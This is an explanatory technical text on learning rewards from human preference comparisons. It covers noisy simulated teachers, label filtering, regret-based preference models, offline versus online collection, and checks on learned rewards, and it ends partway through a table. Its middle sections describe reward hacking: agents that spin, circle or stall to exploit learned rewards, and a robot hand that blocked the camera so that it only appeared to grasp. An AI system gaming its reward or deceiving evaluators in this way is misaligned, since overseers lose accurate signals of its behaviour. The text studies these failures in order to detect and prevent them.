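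The parameter β controls how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. If β is 0, it guesses. As β grows, it approaches a teacher that never errs. Before choosing, the teacher discards the pair if both clips have a total reward below a threshold δ<sub>skip</sub>, and declares a tie if the totals differ by less than δ<sub>equal</sub>. After choosing, it reverses its answer with probability ε. Each of the six standard teachers has at most one weakness:

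| Teacher | Setting | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞ | Always picks the clip with the higher reward |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Makes random errors, mostly on close pairs |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses 10% of its answers, however clear the difference |
| Skip | δ<sub>skip</sub> > 0 | Discards pairs in which both clips are poor |
| Equal | δ<sub>equal</sub> > 0 | Calls close pairs a tie |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Judges mainly by the end of the clip |

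Both thresholds are 10% of the current policy's average reward over the length of a clip. If an agent earns 600 in an episode of 1,000 steps, it averages 30 per 50-step clip, so the threshold is 3. The teacher therefore becomes more demanding as the agent improves. For the short-sighted teacher, the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight, and the first step carries less than 1%.

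Lee, Smith and their co-workers tested PEBBLE and Preference PPO with these teachers on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, which never give a wrong answer, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc, which sometimes do. The result for Stoc is surprising because this teacher follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as the reward model assumes. Evidently, a correct assumption does not make up for noisy labels when there are few labels.

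On Quadruped, the agents learned better from Skip and Equal than from Oracle, possibly because Oracle picks a winner even when two clips are almost identical. The loss then keeps pushing their predicted rewards apart, as if the difference were large. This is some evidence for giving people a tie button, although it comes from one simulated robot. It is weaker evidence about the "can't tell" button, because Skip discards pairs it considers poor, not pairs it cannot judge.

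### What a 10% error rate does

If a teacher reverses 10% of its answers, about 100 of 1,000 labels will be wrong, usually between 80 and 120. Christiano and colleagues' assumption implies a 5% error rate, which would give only about 50 wrong labels.

A few wrong labels can have a large effect because the cross-entropy loss punishes confident errors so heavily. Suppose a reward model has learned the right rule and gives the better clip the same probability in every pair:

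| Probability given to the better clip | Loss from 900 correct labels | Loss from 100 wrong labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9 | 461 | 470 |
| 0.90 | 95 | 230 | 325 |

At 0.99, the wrong labels account for 98% of the loss. The model can reduce the total by becoming less confident, and 0.90 is the best single probability for all pairs. But a neural network can reduce the loss almost to zero by memorising each wrong label as an exception. It might learn, for example, that a stumble is good when one leg is at a particular angle. The agent could then start to seek out that angle. Training goes over the same labels many times, so the network has many chances to learn such exceptions.

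*B-Pref* tried to prevent this by label smoothing, which replaces the labels 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05. On Walker, with 500 comparisons from the Mistake teacher, the gains were marginal. The researchers say they followed Christiano and colleagues, but the 2017 adjustment changed the model's prediction, not the label. In the earlier example of a mistaken answer about two clips whose rewards differ by 6, the 2017 adjustment cut the answer's pull on the reward model to about 0.04, while label smoothing would only cut it to about 0.95. The marginal gains from smoothing are therefore no evidence against the original adjustment.

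### Filtering out suspicious answers

In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) try to identify and remove the wrong labels. They rely on the observation that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label with a high loss early in training is more likely to be wrong.

To decide how high is too high, the program looks at the labels it trusted in the previous update and takes the largest loss among them, ρ. If ρ is 0.1, the model gave every trusted answer a probability of at least e<sup>−0.1</sup>, or 0.905. A reversed answer would then have had a probability of at most 0.095, which means a loss of at least 2.35. RIME's threshold approximates this calculation and adds some tolerance:

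$$\tau = -\ln \rho + \alpha\rho + b_t\, s$$

Here α is a setting of at most 0.5, and s is the standard deviation of the losses. The tolerance b<sub>t</sub>s is necessary because correct labels about unfamiliar behaviour can also have high losses. The weight b<sub>t</sub> decreases during training, so the filter becomes stricter. The program trains on labels whose loss is below the threshold. It also reverses labels whose loss exceeds a second, fixed limit and trains on those.

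Such a filter works badly when the reward model is still random. Before the first question, RIME therefore trains the reward model to imitate the reward that PEBBLE uses for exploration. This also lets the agent keep the Q-function it learned while exploring, which PEBBLE resets. In tests on Walker and Quadruped with 30% wrong answers, this pretraining reduced the usual drop in performance after exploration and sped up the recovery.

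Cheng and colleagues report that RIME significantly outperformed existing methods under noisy answers on six robot-arm and walking tasks. The simulated teacher reversed answers at random, but people's mistakes follow other patterns. A wrong answer about two nearly equal clips has a loss of only about 0.7, so the filter lets it through, but it does little damage. A mistake that most contractors share is more serious, because the reward model will learn it and the filter may then remove the correct answers of the few who disagree.

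The filter could also interfere with the main benefit of online collection. If the agent has found a trick that the reward model confidently scores highly, and a person rejects it, the person's answer has a very high loss. The program may therefore discard the answer or even reverse it, which would reinforce the trick.

Before using a filter, a team can estimate how many answers are wrong by having two people judge some of the same pairs. If each errs independently 10% of the time, they will disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, of the pairs. A higher rate of disagreement may mean that they make more mistakes or want different things. Separating those two causes takes many labels. Cheng and colleagues note that an earlier method for modelling differences between people needed about 100 times as many labels as theirs.

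### Do people add up rewards or judge decisions?

All these methods assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

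$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(R + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

where R is the total reward in the clip and V*(s) is what a perfect agent would still earn from state s onwards. A clip of perfect behaviour has a regret of 0. The probability of preferring a clip follows the same logistic curve as before, with lower regret in place of higher reward.

One of their examples is a task in which every step costs 1 until the agent reaches a goal. Suppose two clips start five steps from the goal and last two steps:

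| Clip | Distance at the end | Total reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks towards the goal | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Walks away from the goal | 7 | −2 | 4 |

Under the summed-reward model, people would choose between these clips at random. Under the regret model, 98% would choose the first, which seems much more plausible. In another example, one car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it when the clip ends, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The car about to crash has the higher total reward, because only the scrape has been penalised so far.

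Knox and colleagues also collected people's preferences in a grid world, a simple environment of squares. Regret predicted these preferences better than summed reward did, and the rewards learned with the regret model led to behaviour that matched people's interests better. The environment had no randomness, so the data do not test the full regret model's assumption that people would prefer a wise decision to a lucky one, such as buying a lottery ticket that happens to win.

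The regret model also has a theoretical advantage, because with unlimited answers it always identifies a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. The summed-reward model can fail to do this, for example when people never make errors. Their answers then show that a reward of 3 is better than 1 and that 1 is better than 0, but not whether an equal chance of 3 or 0 is better than a guaranteed 1.

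The case for summed reward is mainly practical. Calculating regret requires finding the best possible behaviour under the reward still being learned, and that changes with every update. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* accepts that regret fits human data better, but says summed reward is still appealing because it is simpler and so much research builds on it. Summed reward has also often been good enough. With 700 human comparisons, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched training on the true reward. However, they told their contractors to judge only what happened in the clip, and nobody has tried the regret model on the same answers. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best actions, which is less likely if they don't know the task well.

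*Influencing Humans* also mentions contrastive preference learning, which avoids the calculation by learning a policy directly from the answers, without fitting a reward function.

Using the wrong model of how people judge can cause problems even if every answer is sensible. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies the case where people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by summed reward. In the example above, the program would learn a "reward" of 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. An agent trained on these numbers would still go straight to the goal. But comparisons don't determine the zero point, so the program might equally learn 1.5 and −0.5. The agent could then earn 1 each time it stepped away and back, and could repeat this forever instead of finishing. This may help explain why the Atari agents of Ibarz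 and colleagues got stuck repeating moments that people had found promising.

### Tests with people and a real robot since 2025

Human tests remain much rarer than simulated ones. Kharyal and colleagues call the gap alarming, but their own 2026 study shows the typical imbalance. Its online tests on six tasks used only simulated feedback. Its eight human participants rated a fixed set of recordings of two robots, so their answers could not change what the agent did next, whereas answers collected online can.

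In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an online loop with a person and a physical Franka robot arm. The operator watches the arm and takes over with a 3D mouse when it is about to do something wrong, rather than answering questions. The program treats each correction as a comparison of two actions in the same situation, recording the operator's action as preferred and the policy's proposed action as rejected.

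Training then moves the policy's action ã towards the preferred action a<sub>p</sub> and away from the rejected one a<sub>w</sub>, by minimising

$$g(s)\,\big(\lVert \tilde a - a_p \rVert - \lVert \tilde a - a_w \rVert\big)$$

The gate g(s) sets how much the correction counts in situation s, from 0 to 1. It depends on how much higher the Q-function rates the operator's action than the policy's current one. The gate's target is 0.88 if the operator's action is worth 2 more, and 0.12 if the policy's action has become worth 2 more. The robot can therefore rely less on an imperfect correction as its own policy improves. In situations where nobody intervened, training pushes the gate towards 0.

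Mo and colleagues compared the method with five others on three tasks, then tested the trained robots without human help:

| Method | How it uses corrections | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Imitates them, without reinforcement learning | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HACO | Learns values from them, without a task reward | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| HIL-SERL | Adds them to the experience it learns from | 98% | 36% | 16% |
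| PVP (modified) | Uses them to adjust the value estimates | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| SILRI | Keeps the policy close to an imitation of them | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | Treats them as preferences | 100% | 70% | 68% |

OHP-RL has a large lead on the ball task but is practically level with SILRI on the sandbag task. Every success rate is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 trials per task, so the two methods would differ by a single trial on the sandbag task. However, OHP-RL's success rate dropped less when corrections were rough. When the operator only moved the arm to a safe area instead of back on course, it fell from 68% to 52%, while SILRI's fell from 66% to 30%.

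These results do not show that preferences alone can teach a real robot, because the arm also received a reward whenever a camera-based classifier detected success, and it started with a few successful demonstrations. Without reinforcement learning from the task reward, OHP-RL rang the bell in only 34% of trials. Mo and colleagues do not report how many operators took part, so the results may reflect one person's skill. The method also needs an operator who can steer the arm, so it partly loses the original advantage of comparisons, which was that people could judge behaviour they could not demonstrate.

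## Checking whether the learned reward is right

Even if people judge every comparison correctly, the reward model can be wrong. The comparisons cover only behaviour the agent has produced so far, so the reward model has to extrapolate to everything else. Training then pushes the policy towards whatever behaviour scores highest, which the reward model may overrate. An agent **exploits** a reward model when it raises the learned reward through behaviour that people would not want. Researchers also call this reward hacking.

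*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the problem as decision-making with a misspecified model. A learned reward that fits well matches people's preferences on the recorded pairs, but the behaviour it scores highest may still be bad.

### Why 95% accuracy can hide a failure

Suppose a robot arm has to touch a target, and a team holds out 1,000 comparisons to test the reward model. In 950 of them, one clip shows the arm reaching the target and the other shows it stopping short. In the remaining 50, one clip shows the arm spinning on the spot.

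| Behaviour | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the target | 10 | 10 |
| Stops short | 4 | 4 |
| Spins | 0 | 15 |

The reward model ranks the 950 ordinary pairs correctly and the 50 pairs with a spin incorrectly, so its accuracy is 95%. An agent trained on it will still learn to spin, because spinning scores highest.

A test on the new policy's behaviour gives a very different result. If 90% of its clips show spinning, both clips in a random pair will show it 81% of the time, and the person will call a tie. In another 18% of pairs, only one clip shows spinning, and the reward model gets all of these wrong. It can be right only about the remaining 1%, so its accuracy on pairs with a clear winner is at most about 5%. If the policy spins all the time, every pair is a tie and accuracy can't be measured. Some pairs should therefore include a clip from another source, such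 as an older policy.

### Rewards that depend on the wrong feature

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found failures like this on three simulated robot-arm tasks. They recorded 324 trajectories per task from a well-trained policy, mixing in different amounts of random action. A program compared every pair by the true reward, which gave 52,326 comparisons. They then trained one set of agents on the learned reward and another on the true reward:

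| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On all three tasks, the agents trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the agents trained on the true reward. The first group had therefore optimised the learned reward successfully, and the reward itself was faulty.

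Tien and colleagues attribute this to causal confusion, in which the reward model relies on a feature that accompanies good behaviour in the data but does not make it good. In the target task, fast joint movement happened to go with slightly higher rewards, so the reward model gave a small bonus for speed. The agent learned to fold its arm and spin much faster than any arm in the data, which made the bonus very large.

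In the feeding task, most recorded trajectories approached the mouth from the front. In front of the mouth, a reward for moving the spoon backwards ranks positions in the same order as a reward for getting close to the mouth. The two rewards differ only once the spoon passes the mouth. The agent learned to move the spoon towards and even behind the person's head.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved results on the target task. It did not help with feeding, where the confusion involved the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which is relevant to the task. Errors in the answers made the problem worse without lowering the measured accuracy. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out pairs produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy trained on fewer comparisons.

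The reward model also needs the information that people use in their judgments. In a separate feeding test, Tien and colleagues hid the state of the food from the reward model, and success dropped from 97% to 4%. The spoon reached the mouth, but the food fell off on the way. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same limited observations, so only the reward model needed the missing information.

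*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) treats reward hacking as a general problem of shortcut learning and reports that adding a penalty during training helps reward models generalise to unfamiliar data.

### Agents that exploit a frozen reward model

For each of nine Atari games, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the most successful run, froze it and trained a new agent on it. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though having a fully trained reward model from the start could have helped it learn faster. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Training curves from one run of each of these three games show the learned reward rising while the game score collapses.

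Part of the problem is that comparing 25-step clips gives only a rough idea of when something good happened. If the reward model gives its reward slightly too early, for example as the player approaches a key, the agent may be able to collect that reward repeatedly by approaching and backing away.

Comparisons also provide little information about the size of a reward. A clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 and to one worth 100, with the same label each time. The reward model can learn the difference only from further comparisons with clips of intermediate value. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the reward model failed to learn how much more valuable bringing divers to the surface is than shooting enemies, which helped produce an agent that never surfaced.

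Sometimes the loophole comes from people's answers. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent could sometimes gain by letting the ball past and getting an easy hit when play restarted.

### Reward models that fail to train a second agent

A reward model can train its own agent well but train a new one poorly. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, call the original agent the sampler, because its behaviour supplies the clips, and the new agent the relearner. They trained both on Half-Cheetah, the two-legged running robot. A simulated teacher answered 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, spread over 50 rounds. The researchers varied only the sampler's total training, from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten reward models and trained five relearners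 on each.

Longer training gave better samplers but worse relearners. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the comparisons from a long run mostly show good running, and few cover the stage between flailing and running. The sampler no longer needs guidance at that stage, but a new agent does. They did not test this explanation separately, and longer training did not hurt relearners in a small grid world.

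Another experiment used a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms, with rewards for staying in one of them. With a single reward model, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero. With an ensemble of five, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The ensemble hardly improved the samplers, so evaluating only the samplers would have missed its advantage.

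The ensemble helps because the agent seeks the highest predicted reward, even in cells the sampler rarely visited. Suppose the good room gives a reward of 5 per step, and the other room has 200 cells that give none. If the reward model's errors in those cells are independent with a standard deviation of 3, the largest will typically be about 8, enough to make the agent leave the good room. Averaging five independent models reduces the largest error to about 3.7, so the agent stays. Real networks make related errors, so the benefit may be smaller. An ensemble also helps little if all its members have learned the same wrong feature.

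A relearning failure matters if the team plans to reuse the reward for a different robot or a better learning algorithm, because a good sampler is not enough evidence that the reward will work there. If the team needs only a policy for the environment it trained in, it can keep the sampler and discard the reward model.

### Behaviour that only looks right on camera

In 2017, OpenAI used people's feedback to train a robot to grasp objects. The robot instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The people gave reasonable answers given what they saw, but they could not judge depth well from the video. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene as a depth cue.

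*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that such failures can arise when people judge from incomplete observations. In one of them, deceptive inflation, the agent makes its behaviour look better than it is. This can happen without any intent to deceive, if the agent finds behaviour that earns a higher learned reward because people misjudge it.

When people themselves lack the information, they need a better view, such as a second camera angle. The feeding test with hidden food had a different problem. Giving the reward model more inputs would have solved it, because the teacher's answers already reflected where the food was.

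### Four checks, from cheapest to most expensive

**Watching full episodes** takes a few minutes and does not require the true reward. It can reveal behaviour that looks sensible in a two-second clip but achieves nothing when repeated, such as endless rallies in Pong. Displaying the learned reward next to the video, as OpenAI did in some of its demonstrations, makes it easier to notice a high reward for a pointless movement. Viewers cannot see a fault that the camera hides, and they may miss a rare one. Watching also gives little evidence of how the reward model would score behaviour that this agent never tries.

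Christiano and colleagues validated their reward models on randomly chosen comparisons, which mix old and new behaviour. A better test measures accuracy only on recent pairs that include the current policy's behaviour and that the reward model has never trained on. Some of these pairs should compare the current policy with an older one. With 100 pairs, a team can measure an accuracy of about 95% to within roughly 4 percentage points. A sharp drop from the accuracy on older pairs suggests that the policy now behaves in ways the reward model scores less reliably.

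Low accuracy does not always mean that the reward is bad. The reward model of Ibarz and colleagues fitted people's answers worst in the racing game Enduro, where its loss was more than four times the lowest possible. It often failed to separate clips that differed by a single point, but it had learned that crashes are bad, and the agent played well. Which pairs the model gets wrong therefore matters as well as how many. Comparing the model with people's answers also cannot reveal a mistake that those people share.

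One check is to **plot the learned reward against the true reward**. This requires a task with a true reward, so it mainly serves to test the method before using it on a task without one. Each point shows the two rewards for one stretch of behaviour, and if the rewards agree up to scale and zero point, all the points lie on a straight line. The plot should cover short stretches as well as long ones, as Ibarz and colleagues' plots did, because a reward that arrives too early or too late may look fine over 1,000 steps and still be exploitable.

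The result depends on whose behaviour the plot covers. On the feeding task, Tien and colleagues measured the distance between learned and true rewards with EPIC, which ignores differences in scale and zero point. On the recorded trajectories, the distance was 0.136 for a reward learned from noisy answers and 0.165 for one learned from error-free answers. On the behaviour of trained agents, the order reversed, with distances of 0.164 and 0.130, so a plot of the recorded trajectories would have made the worse reward look better.

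**Retraining from scratch on the frozen reward** is the most demanding check, because the new agent may reach behaviour that the old one never tried. It needs no new comparisons for the reward model, but each new agent takes a full training run. One run is not enough, since McKinney and colleagues found that agents retrained on the same reward model varied widely. If the task has no true reward, people have to judge the new agents.

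If the new agent does badly, the team should use the learned reward to score both it and a better agent. If the bad agent scores higher, the reward is wrong. If it scores lower, training probably failed to optimise the reward. Tien and colleagues found the second case on Half-Cheetah. The reward learned from their largest data set gave 816 to an agent trained on the true reward but only 191 to the agent trained on the learned reward, so they attributed the poor result to reinforcement learning.

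A reward that passes a retraining test may still fail when agents optimise it for longer. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, trained new agents successfully on their learned rewards. With longer training, results held up or improved in simulations of highway traffic and pandemic policy, but eventually got worse in a simulation of insulin treatment. A team should therefore retrain for at least as long as it expects anyone to train agents on the reward, and preferably with more than one algorithm.

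### Do continued comparisons prevent exploitation?

Christiano and colleagues wrote that collecting comparisons online prevents the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward. Leike and colleagues argued that a person can spot and correct undesired behaviour during training. The best evidence is from Ibarz and colleagues, who found persistent exploitation only when they froze the reward model. With online comparisons, the learned reward sometimes rose while the game score fell, especially when answers were noisy, but the drops were temporary.

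Online comparisons can correct an exploit. Once the agent uses it often, it appears in the clips, people reject it, and its learned reward falls. This requires that people are still comparing clips and that some clips show better behavior. The correction may take several answers if the reward model allows for random errors in people's answers, as Christiano and colleagues' model did, because this reduces the effect of any answer that contradicts a confident prediction.

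More comparisons do not always fix the learned reward. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues repeatedly added comparisons of the latest policy's behaviour and continued training both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model was still very accurate on test pairs, but the policy still performed poorly. The answers came from the true reward, so human error or a bad camera angle cannot explain the result. Perhaps each correction still left the policy another way to earn a high learned reward without doing the task well.

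In four simulated tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that the performance of several methods, including one like that of Christiano and colleagues, oscillated or declined as more comparisons arrived. This happened because small changes in the learned reward could cause large changes in behaviour. Some of these methods eventually did well, but without a true reward a team would not know when to stop.

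Their own method starts with a human-written reward and learns a correction to it. Each comparison sets the current policy against a fixed reference policy, such as an imitation of earlier human decisions, so behaviour that exploits the reward is always compared with something different. When the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, the program mainly lowers the score of the rejected behaviour, because raising the score of the preferred one might reward mediocre actions by the reference policy. The method matched or outperformed the alternatives on all four tasks and was more stable on three, although each result is an average of only three runs with simulated answers.

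Comparisons can correct the learned reward, but methods that plan with a learned model of the environment, such as UBP2, may also exploit errors in that model's predictions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that both this kind of exploitation and reward hacking are essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. The definition is broad, though, because a model counts as exploitable if it reverses the true order of any two policies, even two bad ones that the agent would never choose. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which the agent can avoid a weaker form of exploitation.

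More comparisons will not correct a fault that people cannot see. Suppose a robot's real grasps succeed 70% of the time, while a fake grasp in front of the camera always looks successful. If people compare a real attempt with a fake one, they will see two successes 70% of the time and call a tie. In the other 30%, they will prefer the fake. If each tie counts as half a win, the fake wins 65% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry model gives it a reward about 0.6 higher, and collecting more answers only makes that wrong estimate more precise.

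Simulated teachers can hide this limit. In one of the four tasks used by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, an agent has to water tomatoes in a grid world, and visiting a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered. Their simulated teacher judged by the true state of the tomatoes, so its answers could reveal when they only looked watered. A person who saw only what the agent saw would have rewarded the agent for visiting the sprinkler.

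## Deciding between online and offline collection in control and robotics

Online comparisons can correct a reward that the agent has begun to exploit, but only while the agent keeps acting and someone keeps judging what it does. Both can be hard to arrange with a physical robot. A team can instead record behaviour first, have people compare the recordings, and train the policy without further trial and error. Whether this works depends mainly on what the recordings contain.

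### The two procedures side by side

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) describes the offline procedure. It starts with a fixed set of trajectories that contain observations and actions but no rewards. A person compares pairs of segments from these trajectories. A Bradley–Terry reward model, fitted to the person's preferences, then assigns a reward to every recorded step. Finally, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm learns a policy from the trajectories and their assigned rewards, without acting in the environment.

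| Step | Online collection | Offline collection |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour to compare | Clips that the current learner produces or selects | Clips from fixed recordings |
| Comparisons | Arrive while the policy trains | Usually finished before the policy trains |
| Reward model | Changes during training | Stays fixed during policy training |
| Policy training | The agent tries new actions | The algorithm avoids actions that the recordings do not cover |
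| Correcting a bad reward | People reject the new behaviour | Needs new comparisons and often new recordings |

The avoidance in the fourth row distinguishes offline algorithms from ordinary ones. A Q-function often overestimates the value of actions missing from its training data. An online agent corrects the estimate when it tries such an action, but an offline algorithm can't try it.

Some offline methods skip the reward model. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It assumes that people judge by regret, and it relies on a mathematical result for policies that earn a small bonus for randomness: under the best such policy, the logarithm of an action's probability shows how good that action is compared with the alternatives. Leaving out discounting, the predicted answer is

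$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{S_A}}{e^{S_A} + e^{S_B}}, \qquad S = \alpha \sum_t \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and α is the weight of the randomness bonus. Suppose α is 1 and each clip has two steps. If the policy gives the actions in clip A probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and those in clip B 0.3 and 0.4, the products are 0.30 and 0.12. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is 0.30/0.42, or 0.71. If the person does choose A, training makes A's actions more likely relative to B's.

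This loss needs neither a learned reward nor a Q-function, so it removes two sources of error. However, it uses only the compared clips, while a reward model can also score the recordings that nobody compared. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) mentions two other methods without a reward model, IPL and DPPO, but keeps the reward model in its own method so that it can use established offline algorithms.

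### What happened when every question came first

Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training. A simulated teacher labeled 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. The policy then trained in the simulator as usual, but the results were poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

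Christiano and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the states the agent visits. A beginner at Pong misses almost every ball, so early clips probably show many lost points and very few wins. Comparing these clips teaches the reward model that missing the ball is bad, but little about how to win. Once the agent can return every ball, it spends its time in rallies that the early clips never showed.

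The true reward is −1 for losing a point, 0 for continuing the rally and +1 for winning. A reward model that has learned only the penalty gives 0 for continuing and for winning, so the agent has no reason to try a winning shot. It may even do better by prolonging the rally, because a new serve brings a new risk of losing. Comparisons collected during training would have included rallies that ended in a win, which the teacher would have preferred.

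Christiano and colleagues conclude that human feedback generally has to be collected during reinforcement learning rather than all beforehand. Their test supports a narrower claim, because the clips came from a policy that could hardly play and nothing kept the agent close to the behaviour in them. Recordings of skilled players would have included won points, and an offline algorithm would have discouraged the agent from straying far from the recorded behaviour.

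### What the recordings have to cover

Suppose a warehouse robot has to reach a shelf as quickly as possible. The recordings show 500 trips along a corridor, which take 12 steps each, and 500 through the loading bay, which take 9. A side door might offer a 5-step route, but the robot never used it in the recordings.

People compare the recorded trips and prefer the faster ones, and with enough answers the reward model learns that every step carries the same penalty. But the recordings don't show whether the door leads to the shelf. The recordings and answers would be the same if it opened into a cupboard, so no algorithm could distinguish the two cases, whether it had 100 comparisons or 100,000. The best route it can reliably learn from this data takes 9 steps, whereas an online agent could try the door and find out where it leads.

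Theorists express this as a condition on the recordings. Let d\*(s, a) be the share of its time that the best policy spends taking action a in state s, and μ(s, a) the share of recorded steps that show this. The condition is

$$\max_{s,a} \frac{d^{*}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} < \infty$$

If the best policy spends 10% of its steps near the door and 1% of the recorded steps are there, the ratio is 10. If no recorded step is there, the ratio is infinite and the condition fails. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) describes this condition as a standard assumption, and in the worst case a necessary one. The recordings have to cover only what the best policy would do, not everything the robot could do.

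Yang and colleagues prove a bound that separates the effect of the recordings from the effect of the comparisons. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{D}{K}}$$

N is the amount of recorded data, K is the number of comparisons, and D measures how complicated the reward is. C measures how poorly the recordings cover the relevant behaviour and is never larger than the corresponding ratio of time shares. If the first term is 0.3 and the second is 0.4 with 100 comparisons, increasing to 400 comparisons reduces the second term to 0.2, but no number of comparisons brings the total below 0.3.

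The coverage requirement applies to individual steps, so no single recording has to show the whole task. If one recording goes from the dock to the door and another from the door to the shelf, the algorithm can join them. Shin and colleagues demonstrated this with recordings of a simulated robot moving between random points in an open maze. None of the segments contained a complete counter-clockwise orbit, but the learned policy circled the maze continuously.

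Offline algorithms handle gaps in the recordings through pessimism, which means treating unfamiliar behaviour as if it will turn out badly. One way is to subtract a penalty from each action's estimated value that shrinks as the number of recorded examples n grows, for instance 4/√n. An action with an estimated value of 10 that appears 4 times then scores 10 − 2 = 8, while an action with an estimated value of 9 that appears 400 times scores 9 − 0.2 = 8.8, so the algorithm chooses the second. Other algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour or rule out rare actions altogether.

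Pessimism also limits how far a policy can exploit errors in the reward model, because it gives little weight to high scores for behaviour unlike the recordings. A pessimistic algorithm would probably have assigned a lower value to the behaviour of Tien and colleagues' robot arm, which spun much faster than any arm in the data. But pessimism also makes the warehouse robot avoid the side door, even if it leads straight to the shelf.

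### The case for recording first

Safety is the most obvious reason to collect data offline. *SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses offline learning for a robot that moves through crowds, because trial and error among pedestrians is risky and expensive. Its recordings come from a simulator, and 23.6% of the runs end in a collision. The runs with collisions are useful because a reward model can hardly learn that collisions are bad from comparisons of clips that show none. Nobody could deliberately collect such recordings among real pedestrians, so the safety advantage depends on having a simulator or records of past accidents.

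Chen and colleagues also use a program instead of people to compare segments. The program picks the segment without a collision or, if both or neither contain one, the segment with more progress towards the goal. It adjusts the label slightly for time spent too close to pedestrians. The labels therefore reflect the designers' idea of politeness, and pedestrians might disagree with it.

When people answer the preference queries, offline collection lets them work at their own pace, even on an irregular schedule, because nobody has to be available while the agent trains.

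A team can also use the same recordings for several goals. Shin and colleagues taught five behaviours from their open-maze recordings, including orbits in both directions and a path shaped like a Z. They also recorded 1,000 random trajectories of a cart with a pole, each 200 steps long, and taught three behaviours from them:

| Behaviour | Average steps in the recordings | Average steps with the learned policy |
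|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pole | 23 | 111 |
| Swinging it clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Swinging it counter-clockwise | 72 | 190 |

Random actions were enough here because a cart and a pole have few possible states. A random policy on a robot with many joints would rarely produce the steps that a backflip needs.

A small number of comparisons can be enough. In a simulated maze, Shin and colleagues scored policies on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets 100. Their method scored 93.5 after 10 comparisons from a simulated teacher, and 86.4 after 15 in a larger maze. They chose the questions by ensemble disagreement, which beat random questions on four of the five tasks they had selected for testing reward learning. They claim in their discussion that it won on all five, but on a traffic task random questions scored 110.1 and disagreement scored 89.0.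 Each result is an average of only three runs.

In a pilot study, six people answered questions about the larger maze. The best version of the method scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for training on the true reward. All six also successfully taught the orbit. Each person first answered 100 random questions, and later questions were chosen from this pool, so the study does not show that people need to answer only 15.

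Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, tested offline learning more widely with human comparisons. They also changed the reward model. In their version, the reward for a step can depend on what happened earlier in the clip, and some steps count more than others:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\sum_t w^A_t r^A_t}}{e^{\sum_t w^A_t r^A_t} + e^{\sum_t w^B_t r^B_t}}$$

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, computes both the rewards r and the weights w. If every weight is 1 and each reward depends only on the current step, this is the usual Bradley–Terry formula. The table gives average scores over eight runs, with four datasets in each row:

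| Tasks | True reward | Usual reward model | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
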